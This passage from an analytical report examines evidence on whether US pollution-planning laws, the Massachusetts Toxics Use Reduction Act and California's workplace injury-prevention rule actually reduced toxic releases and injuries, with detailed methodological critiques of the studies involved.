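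Bui and Kapon also tried to measure how one state's program affected plants in other states. For each plant, they calculated the share of plants in the same industry in other states that had access to technical help or seminars. When that share rose by 10 percentage points, the plant's releases of all chemicals fell by about 10 per cent, or about 18 per cent in late-adopting states. The share of such plants in neighbouring states mattered much less, so ideas seem to have spread more within industries than between neighbouring states. Bui and Kapon suggest that plants in late-adopting states had already learned from programs elsewhere, so their own state's program added less.

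This could also be a statistical accident. Nearly all states adopted programs within a few years of one another, so the share rose in every industry at about the same time. The model accounts for permanent differences between industries and for national changes from year to year, but not for a trend within a single industry. If metal finishers across the country were already giving up a solvent for unrelated reasons, the resulting fall in releases could appear in the model as an effect of hotlines in other states.

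If the spillovers are real, Bennear's comparison would understate the total effect of planning. Some of her unregulated plants probably learned from plants in planning states, and many could get technical help in their own states, so her comparison would measure what planning adds to free advice. Ramirez Harrington's comparison across states would have the same problem. Her data could show little effect from a planning requirement even if it had produced useful ideas, as long as those ideas spread quickly.

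### What reported pounds leave out

All of these studies rely on plants' own reports. Bui (2011), in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, an earlier draft of the work with Kapon, points out that regulators cannot validate the releases that plants report. In Bui and Kapon's data, reported releases rose by almost 22 per cent where states charged a fee for filing TRI reports. A filing fee is unlikely to make a factory pollute more. Bui thinks the increase may reflect a change in reporting, and the fees give regulators another occasion to examine what plants submit.

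Penalties for failing to file were associated with a 23 per cent fall in reported releases. Chemicals covered by the Clean Air Act, which regulators can check more easily, accounted for nearly all of the fall. A planning requirement could distort reported releases in the same way.

A plant reports a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount, so some reductions are missing from the data. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds a year and the solvent factory cuts its use from 12,000 pounds to 9,000. It then stops reporting the solvent. Ranson and colleagues think this makes their estimates too low. Bui and Kapon include only plants that reported every year, so they would exclude the factory if the solvent was the only listed chemical it used. Their rule also excludes plants that opened or closed, and it leaves about a third of the available records. Bui found that plants entered and left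 the TRI at almost twice the rate in states with reduction goals as in other states, so the plants that reported every year may not represent the rest.

Measuring pollution by weight can also mislead. Suppose the factory stops releasing 1,000 pounds of a mild solvent and instead releases 50 pounds of one that is 100 times as toxic per pound. Its releases fall by 95 per cent, but its toxicity-weighted releases, which count each pound in proportion to the harm it can do, rise to five times their previous level. Bennear reports a fall in pounds, and Bui and Kapon also add up chemicals by weight, so neither result shows whether the air became less dangerous.

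A plant may also move pollution instead of preventing it. *Can adoption of pollution prevention techniques reduce pollution substitution* (2019) notes that earlier studies of prevention techniques had not tested for shifts between releasing, treating and recycling waste. As a related check, Ranson and colleagues repeated their analysis for all the chemical waste a plant generates, including what it treats, recycles or burns for energy, and found similar effects. Plants therefore do not seem to have cut releases simply by sending more waste to treatment.

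Federal air rules could also make planning laws look more effective than they were. Chemicals regulated under the Clean Air Act make up about half of TRI releases by weight, and plants cut them sharply in the same years that states set up their programs. In Bui and Kapon's sample, average air releases of these chemicals were 40 per cent lower after states adopted programs, while those of other TRI chemicals were 19 per cent lower. Federal rules apply in every state, but the standards vary by industry and usually by state. They would bias a study of planning laws if they affected plants in planning states more than plants elsewhere.

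Errors in the TRI can affect studies that try to exclude chemicals regulated under the Clean Air Act. The Act covers all 17 priority chemicals that the EPA asked companies to cut voluntarily under its 33/50 program, but Bui and Kapon found that the TRI marked only two of them as covered. After correcting the list and excluding every regulated chemical, they found a larger effect of state programs, which is good evidence that federal air rules did not cause the effect.

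The 33/50 program shows how easily a general decline in releases can be mistaken for the effect of a policy. Its goal was to halve releases of the 17 chemicals by 1995, and companies met it a year early. Bui and Kapon cite two studies that found the program effective and two that did not. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) ask whether companies might have made the reductions seen under such a program anyway. The same doubt applies to the agency's Strategic Goals Program for metal finishers. Its members had made large improvements since 1992, but Coglianese and Nash report that many of these came before the program began in 1998.

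### Laws older than the data

The TRI has little or no usable data from before many states adopted their programs. Researchers distrust the 1987 reports, so usable data begin in 1988. By 1990, 27 states had a program, and 61 per cent of the plants in Bui and Kapon's sample were in states that adopted one in 1989 or earlier.

The strongest result in the table above, the 24 per cent cut in early-adopting states, relies on little data from before adoption. Only 1,692 of the roughly 62,800 annual plant reports from those states predate adoption. All of them must be 1988 reports from states that adopted in 1989, because no other early-adopting state has usable data from before adoption. The estimate therefore depends on a single baseline year, the first in which researchers consider the reports reliable. If plants in those states had unusually high releases in 1988, a return to normal levels would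 look like an effect of the program.

The raw averages differ considerably from the estimate. In early-adopting states, average releases were 0.7 per cent higher after adoption than before, and releases of chemicals outside the Clean Air Act were 69 per cent higher. But the average before adoption covers only plants in the 1989 states, while the average after adoption covers plants in all the early-adopting states. Bui and Kapon's model corrects for this difference by comparing each plant with itself. It also uses logarithms, so the largest polluters have less influence on the estimate.

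Bui and Kapon tried to rule out coincidence by repeating their analysis with false adoption dates, one to four years before each state's real one. They found no effect at the false dates, as expected if the programs' effect was real. But for a state that adopted in 1989, a false date of 1988 leaves no earlier year of data for comparison. The test therefore applies mostly to states that adopted in 1990 or later, while the clearest effects were in states that adopted before then.

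Bui and Kapon also considered whether high pollution might have led states to adopt programs. The EPA did not publish the first usable TRI data until October 1990, after 27 states had already acted, so the data could not have influenced those states. Legislators could still have known about pollution in other ways. As a further check, they used the ratio of a state's debt to its revenue, assuming that it affects whether a state adopts a program but not how much its plants pollute. They found no sign of bias. The assumption is debatable, because states in financial trouble may also have struggling factories that produce and release less.

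In a January 2011 draft covering 7,157 plants, Bui estimated that the state laws cut releases by 24 per cent in early-adopting states and 5 per cent in late-adopting ones, fairly close to the later figures. She also credited the federal law of 1990 with cutting average releases by 65 to 76 per cent. That is hard to believe, since the November draft reports that releases of chemicals not covered by the Clean Air Act fell by only 20 per cent over the whole period. The federal law reached every state at once, so there were no states without it to compare with. In the November draft, Bui instead uses differences in federal grants between states, and finds that an extra $100,000 was associated with a 1 to 1.5 per cent fall in releases.

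### When states adopt at different times

Estimating a law's effect is also harder when states adopt it in different years. A standard panel model can use a state that has already adopted the law as part of the comparison group for a state that adopts it later. If the law's effect is still growing in the earlier state, this comparison biases the estimate.

Suppose two states each start with releases of 100, and only the law affects releases. The law lowers releases to 90 in its first year and to 70 in every later year. One state adopts the law in year 2 and the other in year 3.

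| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adopts in year 2** | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| **Adopts in year 3** | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Between years 1 and 2, releases fall by 10 in the state that adopts the law and do not change in the other state, so the estimated effect is −10, which is correct. Between years 2 and 3, releases fall by 10 in the state that has just adopted the law, but by 20 in the state that already had it. The estimated effect is −10 − (−20) = +10, so the law appears to have increased releases. The standard model averages the two estimates and gives an effect of zero. The law actually cut releases by 10, 30 and 10 in the three state-years in which it was in force, an average of about 17.

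The same model can also overstate the reduction. If the law cut releases by 30 in its first year but only by 10 in its second, the model would estimate an effect of −40, although the true average is about −23. There would be no error if the effect were immediate and constant.

If planning laws have any effect, it probably grows over time. Ranson and colleagues found that a single project cuts releases immediately and that the cut lasts, so a law that leads to a few extra projects each year should have a larger effect as those projects add up. Standard estimates would then tend to be too small.

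Bui and Kapon's estimates are particularly vulnerable to this problem. Nearly every state had a program by 1991 and only Nebraska adopted one after 1992, so almost no state was without a program for most of the 16 years. Among the early-adopting states, plants in states that adopted in 1989 could be compared only with plants in states that already had a program. Bennear's comparison should be less vulnerable, because most states never adopted a planning law and their plants could be used for comparison throughout.

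Ranson and colleagues avoid part of the problem by treating each year as a separate experiment. They compare plants that started a project that year with plants that did not, over the five years before that year and the five years starting with it. Comparison plants may have done projects in other years, which could distort the result. Ranson and colleagues did not apply this method to the state laws.

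Researchers could estimate the effect of planning laws by comparing each state that adopted one only with states that never did. Planning laws leave about 36 states for this comparison, unlike the programs that Bui and Kapon studied. The comparison would also show how the effect changed from year to year. States that adopted their laws in the 1990s would have at least two years of data from before the law, while Massachusetts, which passed its law in 1989, would have only one.

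## What has the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act achieved since 1989?

Massachusetts collects better data than almost any other state with a pollution-planning law. Since 1990, large users of toxic chemicals there have reported how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release, and both figures have fallen steeply. But the state collects these figures only from plants covered by the law, so the data can't be used to estimate how much of the decline would have happened without it.

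The Toxics Use Reduction Act passed both houses unanimously, and Governor Michael Dukakis signed it on 24 July 1989. One of its goals was to halve the state's toxic waste by 1997. The Act also created the Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI), a research and training centre at the University of Massachusetts Lowell. A business association and a campaign group backed the Act, according to TURI's *Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA)*.

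### What a firm has to do

The Act covers plants that have at least ten full-time workers, operate in manufacturing, mining, transport, wholesale or some services, and use a listed chemical above a threshold. According to the state's Department of Environmental Protection (MassDEP), the annual threshold is 25,000 pounds for a chemical the plant makes or processes, 10,000 pounds for one it uses in other ways, such as cleaning, and 1,000 pounds or less for the most hazardous substances. In 2024, 425 plants reported on 130 of the more than 1,700 listed chemicals.

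The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 10* requires each plant to report every year how many pounds of each chemical it used and where the chemical went. Suppose the solvent factory uses 40,000 pounds of solvent in a year. None of it leaves in the metal parts, so all 40,000 pounds are byproduct, the Act's word for everything that comes out of a process other than the product. If 15,000 pounds evaporate through the vents, the factory reports them as on-site releases. It reports the other 25,000 pounds, which leave in drums for a waste contractor, as transfers off site. Byproduct includes waste that the plant later treats, so a filter on the vents would cut the factory's releases but not its byproduct.

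The factory also pays an annual fee based on how many chemicals it uses and how many people it employs. Fees raised $5.6 million in the 1995 fiscal year, according to the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Program's *Report on the Toxics Use Reduction Program*. That is nearly $10,000 for each of the 580 plants that had written a plan in 1994. The money pays for enforcement by MassDEP and for two support bodies. TURI trains planners, gives grants and runs a laboratory that tests less toxic cleaning methods. The Office of Technical Assistance sends engineers free of charge to any firm that asks. The office keeps what its engineers see confidential unless they find an imminent danger or the law requires disclosure.

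Since July 1994, plants have also had to write or update a plan every two years. *Section 11* of the Act requires each plant to evaluate ways of reducing toxics in each production unit and to list the measures it will adopt, with their expected costs and savings and a schedule. The plant must also ask all its employees for suggestions six months before the plan is due. A state-licensed planner then certifies the plan, swearing under the Code of Massachusetts Regulations that it shows a good-faith and reasonable effort to identify and evaluate options. The plan stays at the plant, but MassDEP receives a summary and audits several plans a year.

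Plants do not have to carry out their plans. Section 11 requires a schedule but does not oblige the plant to keep to it, and MassDEP's *Toxics Use Reduction Information Release* (2026) confirms that plants need not adopt the techniques they identify. The planner therefore certifies only how well the plant looked for reductions.

Some plants found measures that saved them money. Cranston Print Works, a textile printer in Webster, used sulphuric acid to neutralise its alkaline wastewater. It switched to carbon dioxide, which eliminated 2.66 million pounds of acid a year. The equipment cost about $93,000 and saves at least $73,000 a year, so it paid for itself in about 15 months.

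### The official record

In a 2018 fact sheet, *Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA)*, TURI reported that between 1990 and 2016 Massachusetts companies cut their use of toxic chemicals by 66 per cent, their byproduct by 72 per cent and their on-site releases by 92 per cent. TURI called the figures preliminary and did not explain how it calculated them.

MassDEP's latest figures, for 2024, vary greatly with the baseline. The table gives changes in the pounds that plants reported and production-adjusted changes, which correct for changes in output.

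| | All plants, pounds, 1990–2024 | 2007 group, pounds, 2007–2024 | 2007 group, production-adjusted, 2007–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use** | −53% | −53% | −71% |
| **Byproduct** | −55% | −33% | −59% |
| **Shipped in products** | −36% | −16% | −49% |
| **On-site releases** | −91% | −74% | −84% |
| **Transfers off site** | −33% (from 1991) | +6% | −35% |

The 2007 group covers the industries and chemicals that were subject to reporting in 2007 and still were in 2024, at the same threshold. MassDEP uses it because the reporting rules have changed so often that totals for all plants are not comparable from year to year. In a similar group that starts in 2000, use fell by 80 per cent and releases by 93 per cent, both adjusted for production.

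Most of the drop in total use came after 2003. Total use was 1.22 billion pounds in 1990 and 1.2 billion in 2003, though by then the state had added chemicals to the list and most plants had raised their output. By 2024 it was 561 million pounds.

MassDEP also says the state met its goal of halving toxic waste within the program's first decade, but the waste did not fall by half in pounds. Plants reported 127 million pounds of byproduct in 1990. In 2000, just the plants in the group tracked from that year generated 115 million pounds. The claim can be true only after adjusting for output and for changes in the reporting rules.

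The figures for the 2007 group also leave out chemicals that plants claim as trade secrets. In 2024 seven plants claimed trade secrecy for 163 million pounds of chemical use, or 29 per cent of the state total. If any plant in the group began making such claims after 2007, the chemicals it claimed would have dropped out of the figures, which would look like a reduction in use.

### Adjusting for production

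To adjust for production, MassDEP divides the pounds a group reports by the growth in its output since the base year. The program's data for 1990 to 1995, in millions of pounds, show how much difference this makes:

| | 1990 | 1993 | 1995 | Change in pounds, 1990–95 | Production-adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Use** | 876 | 731 | 805 | −8% | −20% |
| **Byproduct** | 108 | 95 | 87 | −19% | −30% |
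| **On-site releases** | 20 | 11 | 8 | −60% | −67% |

A 20 per cent cut from 876 million pounds would leave 701 million, but plants used 805 million. The adjustment for output therefore implies that output grew by about 15 per cent (805 ÷ 701 = 1.15), and the byproduct figures imply the same growth. If plants had used the same amount of toxic chemicals per unit of output as in 1990, their total use would have risen to about 1,007 million pounds.

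The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Program mixed the two measures when it announced that firms had used "72 million pounds or 20% less toxic chemicals". Actual use fell by 72 million pounds, or 8 per cent. A 20 per cent fall would have been 175 million pounds.

Neighbours and workers are exposed to the actual pounds, but production-adjusted figures are a better guide to whether plants have become less wasteful, which is what a plan is supposed to achieve. The two measures can move in opposite directions. In the 2007 group, transfers off site rose by 6 per cent in pounds but fell by 35 per cent after adjusting for output, which MassDEP estimates grew by 63 per cent.

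The adjustment assumes that chemical use rises in proportion to output, but often it does not. Suppose the solvent factory loses 10,000 pounds a year to evaporation regardless of output, and uses another 10,000 pounds on the parts it cleans. If output grows by 15 per cent, the factory uses 21,500 pounds. Dividing by 1.15 gives about 18,700, which counts as a production-adjusted cut of 6.5 per cent from the original 20,000, even though the factory has not changed its practices.

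Firms also report their own output growth, and small errors compound because the yearly ratios are multiplied together. If the 2007 group had overstated its growth by one percentage point a year, the true production-adjusted fall would be about 51 per cent instead of 59 for byproduct, and about 23 per cent instead of 35 for transfers.

### Reductions that came before the plans

Plants did not have to finish their first plans until July 1994. Between 1990 and 1993, their annual releases fell from 20 million pounds to 11 million, three-quarters of the total fall by 1995. Their use of toxic chemicals was higher in 1995 than in 1993. Some firms may have acted early because they knew they would have to write plans, and the yearly reports and fees may have prompted others. The early figures are also unreliable, because many firms had not yet learned to report accurately. Still, the timing makes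 it hard to credit the planning requirement with most of the early drop in releases.

Releases also fell much faster than byproduct, which suggests that plants were mostly keeping waste from escaping instead of producing less of it. In 1990 plants released 18.5 per cent of their byproduct. At that rate, they would have released 16 million of the 87 million pounds of byproduct they produced in 1995, 4 million less than in 1990. Releases actually fell by 12 million pounds, so about two-thirds of the fall came from plants releasing a smaller share of their waste, by treating it, recycling it or shipping it off site. The remaining third came from source reduction, which is the purpose of the plans.

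Federal air rules also push firms to capture emissions, and releases fell in other states too, including New England states without a comparable law. The multi-state studies differ on how much planning laws contributed to these declines.

### Closures and thresholds

One plant accounts for a large part of the fall in use. Styrolution, which made polystyrene, used more than a quarter of the toxic chemicals reported in Massachusetts in 2007, excluding trade secrets, and closed its plant there in 2014. Use by the rest of the 2007 group fell by at most 37 per cent, from no more than 594 million pounds in 2007 to 375 million in 2024. With Styrolution included, the fall was 53 per cent.

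Adjusting for production does not solve the problem. Between 2013 and 2015 the group's use fell by 35 per cent but MassDEP's output index fell by only 10 per cent, so the recorded production-adjusted reduction was 28 per cent. Other plants may have contributed, but a closure on that scale must explain most of that reduction. If customers now buy their polystyrene from another state, the chemical use has moved there.

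TURI left Styrolution out of its chart for 2007 to 2019, as its *Most Recent Progress on Toxics Use Reduction* explains. *Enhancing Competitiveness through Toxics Use Reduction* (Hannahan, Tenney and Hudson, 2026) includes the company in its figures, and reports that companies under the Act had cut their use of toxics by 67 per cent since 2000 while raising production by 51 per cent. Without Styrolution, the cut would be 56 per cent at most.

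The polystyrene plant's closure barely affected byproduct, because such plants turn most of their raw material into product. Byproduct is therefore a better guide to what the other plants did, although some closures affect it too. MassDEP attributes a large drop in sulphuric acid waste in 2024 mainly to a plant closure.

Plants can also leave the data without closing. Of the 26 that stopped filing in 2024, nine had closed, 13 had fallen below the reporting thresholds and one had too few workers. The other three had failed to report, and MassDEP has begun enforcement against them. If each of the 13 still used just under 25,000 pounds of one chemical, together they would account for less than 0.1 per cent of the state's use. But if each still let nearly 10,000 pounds of solvent evaporate, their releases would total about 130,000 pounds, equal to 7 per cent of everything that plants in the state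 reported releasing on site that year.

In the 1990s the program said that about 450 of 943 firms had stopped filing, most often because they had reduced or eliminated their use of listed chemicals. A later count by the Office of Technical Assistance covered 613 firms that had left the program, and the agencies knew that only 198 of them (32 per cent) had done so by cutting their use. About a sixth had closed or moved, another sixth had gained exemptions, and nobody knew why most of the others had left.

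### A test of the free advice

The Office of Technical Assistance's evaluation of its own visits to firms is the closest to a controlled test of any part of the Act. *The Effect of Providing On-site Technical Assistance for Toxics Use Reduction* (Reibstein, 2006) compared 443 firms that the office had visited with 612 that it had not, using the firms' reports from 1993 to 2002. It calculated each firm's expected use of a chemical by multiplying its first-year use by the later growth in its output, and counted any use below that figure as a reduction.

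Firms that invite an adviser may be more eager to improve than other firms. To address this selection bias, Reibstein also compared against firms that the office would visit only later, since they too were the kind of firm that asks for help.

| | Visited | Not yet visited | Never visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Improvement on the previous year, year of visit** | 20.5% | 6.2% | 4.3% |
| **Same measure, year after visit** | 15.1% | 4.4% | 5.4% |
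| **Share of chemical reports that improved, year of visit** | 64% | 57% | 55% |
| **Same measure, year after visit** | 67% | 56% | 55% |
| **Byproduct as a share of use, 1994–2002** | 10.3% | 22.2% | 20.9% |

The improvements in the top two rows are percentages of the firm's use of the chemical in its first year in the data. The figures for unvisited firms cover the same calendar years.

Visited firms did clearly better on these measures, but the samples are small. The 64 per cent figure is based on 243 chemical reports, and the gap of 7 percentage points between visited and not-yet-visited firms is only about twice its standard error. Reports from the same firm are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The evaluation also gives identical counts for firms visited in 1999 and in 2000, which looks like a copying error.

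Regression to the mean is a bigger worry. Reibstein notes that many firms asked for help after an inspector found a violation. Suppose the solvent factory normally uses 20,000 pounds a year, but a leaking valve raises that to 26,000. An inspector notices, the factory calls the office, and its use returns to 20,000 the next year. If the factory also used 20,000 pounds in its first year and its output has not changed, Reibstein's method would show a 30 per cent improvement in the year of the visit, even if the adviser contributed nothing. Comparing the factory with firms that will ask for help later does not remove this effect, because those firms have not yet had their bad year.

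The byproduct figures are weaker evidence than they look. Visited firms already had a much lower ratio of byproduct to use than other firms in 1994, the first year in the comparison, and their ratio rose from 7.7 to 11.3 per cent by 2002. The lasting gap could reflect differences in what the firms make. Reibstein nevertheless attributes all of it to the visits when he estimates that they prevented about 47 million pounds of byproduct.

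Reibstein also estimates that the visits cut use by 63 million pounds over six years. This assumes that, without a visit, the firms would have kept increasing their use by about 2.5 per cent relative to output. But firms that the office never visited cut their use by more each year, on average, than visited firms did. With their record as the baseline, the estimate would have been zero or less. He argues that these firms never asked for help because they did not need it, which is plausible but also makes them a poor comparison group.

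The office also asked researchers at Boston University, led by Robert Kaufmann, to analyse the same data independently. Among the 25 chemicals they studied, visits were associated with a statistically significant fall in use for nine and in byproduct for three. Chance alone would produce about one such result among 25 chemicals, so it probably doesn't explain the finding on use. The researchers had not yet published the work when the evaluation came out.

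The results make it likely that the visits helped, though by less than the office claimed. That fits the 20 per cent cut in releases that Bui and Kapon associated with technical help across the states. Neither result isolates the effect of the planning requirement. Every firm in Reibstein's three groups had to write plans, so he could measure only the added effect of advice.

### The 2006 amendments

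The Massachusetts Legislature changed the law in the same year with *An Act Amending the Toxics Use Reduction Act*. It let a council of state officials designate up to ten chemicals a year as higher hazard and set a reporting threshold of 1,000 pounds for them. It also exempted the chemicals in fuel that a plant burns for heat or power, unless energy is its main business. A rule change like this exemption can easily look like a change in pollution. Between 2005 and 2006, the number of plants that reported polycyclic aromatic compounds, which occur in fuel oil, fell from 127 to 31, and reported use of the compounds fell from 11.1 million pounds to 3.7 million.

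The amendments also loosened the planning duty. After one toxics plan and two updates, a plant may now plan to save energy, water or materials instead, if it returns to toxics in the next planning year. Alternatively, it may run an environmental management system that covers its listed chemicals. Trends since 2006 therefore partly reflect plants that no longer write a toxics plan every two years.

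Some of the most convincing reductions are in chemicals on the higher-hazard list. When the state lowered the reporting threshold for trichloroethylene, a carcinogenic solvent, the number of plants reporting it rose from nine in 2007 to 27 in 2008. By 2024 six plants reported it, and reported use had fallen from 536,000 pounds to 30,000. Plants dropping below the 1,000-pound threshold cannot account for much of that fall, because 21 plants each using just under that amount would use less than 21,000 pounds in total.

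The cause of the fall is less clear. Federal rules now restrict trichloroethylene too, and TURI's own projects seem to have played a small part. Reported use of trichloroethylene and three related solvents on the higher-hazard list fell by about 2.5 million pounds from 2017 to 2024. Hannahan and colleagues credit TURI's work on this family of solvents with eliminating 62,100 pounds between 2017 and 2025, about one-fortieth as much.

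### What a proper comparison would need

Researchers would have to measure the same thing inside and outside Massachusetts. According to Reibstein, only New Jersey also collects data on both the chemicals that enter a plant and those that leave it, and one state is too few for comparison. Plants in every state do report their releases to the TRI. Releases are a poor measure of source reduction, but they would allow a difference-in-differences study comparing Massachusetts plants with similar plants in states without a planning law. The study would have to follow individual plants, so that a closure did not count as a success, and check whether a few very large plants drove the result.

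It could also use the Act's timetable. Yearly reporting began with data for 1990, but the first plans were due in 1994, so the TRI has six years of usable data, 1988 to 1993, from before the planning deadline. If Massachusetts plants began to improve faster than plants elsewhere only after 1994, the plans would be a likely cause. If they began to do so in 1990, the reports and fees would be more likely causes. The two explanations would be harder to tell apart if firms prepared for the deadline early.

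The free advice from the Office of Technical Assistance would be easier to test. In a year when the office had more requests than it could handle, it could visit applicants in random order and compare the firms it had visited with those still waiting. Both groups would contain a similar mix of keen firms and firms recovering from a bad year, and every applicant would still get a visit.

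## Do required workplace safety programs reduce injuries?

California has required nearly every employer to have a written safety program since July 1991. As with the Massachusetts toxics law, this leaves few employers in the state to compare against. But California's inspectors check for the program on almost every visit and record what they find, so researchers can track injury rates at employers after they are caught breaking the rule. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, did this in the main study of the rule, *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2012). Injury rates fell after inspectors cited a workplace for a specific failure, such as not training its workers, but not after they cited it only for lacking a written program. RAND found no sign that the rule had reduced deaths across the state.

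### What employers must do

The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Injury and Illness Prevention Program* sets out the full rule, which requires a written and "effective" program. Under it, the solvent factory would have to name the person in charge of safety, make sure workers follow safe practices, and let them report hazards without fear of reprisal. It would have to inspect the workplace on a schedule and whenever a new solvent or machine created a new hazard. It would also have to investigate injuries, correct the hazards it found, and train its workers. It would have to keep records of inspections and training for at least a year, though the smallest employers have lighter duties.

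Unlike the Massachusetts act, the rule requires employers to carry out their plans, so a factory that promises training in its program but never provides it has broken the law.

According to CalChamber's *Am I required to have a written Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, a two-part rule had already required California employers since April 1977 to have a program for the hazards they expected and to make periodic inspections. Under the 1991 version, which added detailed requirements, inspectors had to assess the program on every visit, and citations rose fourfold. Comparing injuries before and after 1991 therefore shows, at best, the effect of replacing a short, lightly enforced planning law with a longer one.

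### Two kinds of violation

The RAND study's detailed results are in Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2011), an October 2011 draft with the same title that RAND had not yet formally reviewed. The study covers manufacturing, transport and utilities, wholesale trade and health care. The researchers left out construction and agriculture, two of the most dangerous industries, mainly because the injury data did not match the inspection records. Construction companies, for instance, report injuries for the whole firm, while inspectors visit single sites.

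Between July 1991 and April 2007, inspectors in these sectors cited employers 9,508 times for having no written program. They cited 822 failures to train workers, 701 failures to look for hazards and 492 failures to investigate injuries. According to Insurance Journal, about 20 per cent of inspections led to a citation only for the missing document and about 5 per cent to a citation for a specific failure.

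The difference partly reflects how thoroughly inspectors checked. An inspector can check in a minute whether a written program exists, but has to talk to workers to find out whether their training was useful. Officials at Cal-OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, told the researchers that many inspectors asked little beyond whether a written program existed. Agency policy also discouraged citations for specific failures unless at least one was serious, so investigating further often led to no additional citations. Inspections did not get longer after the rule took effect. Inspectors at the 10th percentile found 0.22 program violations per visit, compared with 0.65 at the 90th.

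Employers faced little financial penalty for violating only the requirement to have a written program. The median fine was about $140, and Cal-OSHA inspected 8,000 to 10,000 of the state's more than 700,000 workplaces a year, or roughly one in 80. The expected fine for an average workplace without a program was therefore less than $2 a year.

### Three sets of injury records

Mendeloff and colleagues matched the inspection records to three sources of data on injuries, each with different gaps.

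| Source | Measure | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| **OSHA Data Initiative** | Injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, from employers' own logs | Mostly workplaces with 40 or more staff, chiefly in manufacturing, from 1996 |
| **Insurance rating bureau** | A firm's claims compared with the average for similar firms | Single-site firms above a minimum premium, with claims from 1991 |
| **State workers' compensation system** | Injury reports per worker | All sizes, from 2001, with about a quarter of reports missing |

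They began by asking whether employers that broke the rule already had worse safety records. In the first two sources, employers cited for specific failures did, especially those cited for poor training or for not investigating injuries. But employers cited for having no written program had better records than the rest.

The second result is odd, because employers without a written program should have more injuries if writing one prevents them. The researchers suspect underreporting, since most of the workplaces without a program were small, and small workplaces are known to report fewer of their injuries. Inspectors also found an average of 5.6 violations of all kinds at workplaces without a program, compared with 2.3 at the others, so the workplaces without one do not look safer. But the same pattern appears in the insurance data, which should be less affected by underreporting. Small workplaces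 may also manage their hazards well without writing anything down.

### What happened after a citation

The more direct test compares injury rates before and after an inspection. Mendeloff and colleagues compared the change in rates at workplaces cited under the rule with the change at other inspected workplaces, a form of difference-in-differences. They left out the year of the inspection because a serious accident often prompts the visit and would inflate that year's rate. They also analysed accident investigations separately, since a company may take more care after a serious accident whatever the inspector does.

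The table gives the results from the OSHA Data Initiative, converted from logarithms to percentages. The brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the draft's standard errors.

| Citation | After other inspections | After accident investigations |
|---|---|---|
| **No written program** | +16% (−11 to +52) | +9% (−19 to +48) |
| **Any specific failure** | −20% (−36 to +1) | −10% (−26 to +10) |
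| **Not training workers** | −36% (−61 to +5) | −23% (−42 to +2) |
| **Not looking for hazards** | +2% (−64 to +184) | −48% (−69 to −13) |
| **Not investigating injuries** | −24% (−58 to +39) | −6% (−49 to +72) |

The researchers put most weight on the 20 per cent fall after a specific citation in an inspection not prompted by an accident. The draft gives this as 26 per cent in places, but the underlying logarithm, −0.22, corresponds to 20 per cent. Insurance Journal reported the published result as a fall of more than 20 per cent over two years.

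The estimate is based on 47 inspections. If citations had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The result for training is based on only nine inspections, but a similar effect in 34 inspections that followed accidents makes it somewhat more credible. The only statistically significant result comes from ten accident investigations that cited a failure to look for hazards. Mendeloff and colleagues discount it because inspectors may have cited this failure because of the accident.

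The state workers' compensation data show no effect of any citation, but the test could hardly have detected one. The researchers added one to each injury rate before taking logarithms. The average rate in these records is about 0.05 injuries per worker, so a 20 per cent fall would lower the figure from 1.05 to 1.04, or about 1 per cent. The standard error of the estimate is about 2 per cent, so these data can't confirm the 20 per cent fall or count against it.

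Mendeloff described the effects as "real, but not very large", according to Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012). The published headline finding was cautious about the effect's size, but the draft's figures leave some doubt about whether the effect was real.

### Other explanations for the fall

Many Cal-OSHA inspections follow complaints, and since 1993 the agency has aimed many of its planned inspections at firms whose insurance claims are at least 25 per cent above the average for similar firms. Comparing inspected workplaces only with one another deals with part of this selection problem.

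But inspectors do not issue citations at random either, so regression to the mean could produce the pattern in the table even if the rule had no effect. Suppose two workplaces both normally have eight injuries per 100 workers. In the year before the inspection, one has ten by bad luck and the other has seven. The inspector asks more questions at the first because of its recent record, and cites it for poor training. The inspector cites the second only for the missing document. Both then return to eight, so injuries fall by 20 per cent after the specific citation and rise by 14 per cent after the citation for paperwork, which is close to what the study found.

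The design does not rule this out. The draft's appendix lists data from the OSHA Data Initiative for only 1996, 1999, 2002 and 2005, so each comparison seems to be between two individual years. The models behind the table adjust for the year, the type of inspection, any penalty and whether the workplace is in manufacturing, but not for the injury rate before the inspection.

But bad luck probably explains only some of the fall. In the same data, ten extra injuries per 100 workers in the year before an inspection raised the odds of a specific citation by only about 15 per cent. Because that link is so weak, cited and uncited workplaces probably did not differ enough beforehand to explain a 20 per cent gap.

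The inspector may also have found other violations for the firm to fix. Inspections that cited a failure to train found 1.2 serious violations on average, compared with 0.4 in other inspections. If the solvent factory is cited for both poor training and an unguarded machine, its injuries may fall because it installs a guard. The models adjust for whether there was any penalty but not for the number or type of other violations.

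Citations may also have led some employers to record injuries more fully, which would hide part of any real improvement.

### The effect of a rule and the effect of enforcing it

Even if the 20 per cent fall is entirely real, it measures the effect of an inspector catching a violator. A legislature deciding whether to pass such a rule needs to know how many injuries there would be with and without it.

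Suppose there are 1,000 workplaces with the same injury rate, and 600 of them already train their workers and look for hazards before the rule takes effect. Another 100 start because of the rule. The other 300 ignore it until inspectors catch one and make it start a program. If a working program cuts injuries by 20 per cent, the 100 new programs reduce total injuries by 2 per cent, and the one enforced program reduces them by a further 0.02 per cent. RAND measured the 20 per cent reduction at workplaces like the one inspectors caught. But the rule's total effect depends almost entirely on how many employers start a program without being caught. Nobody knows how many did so in California, because no survey recorded what employers were doing before 1991.

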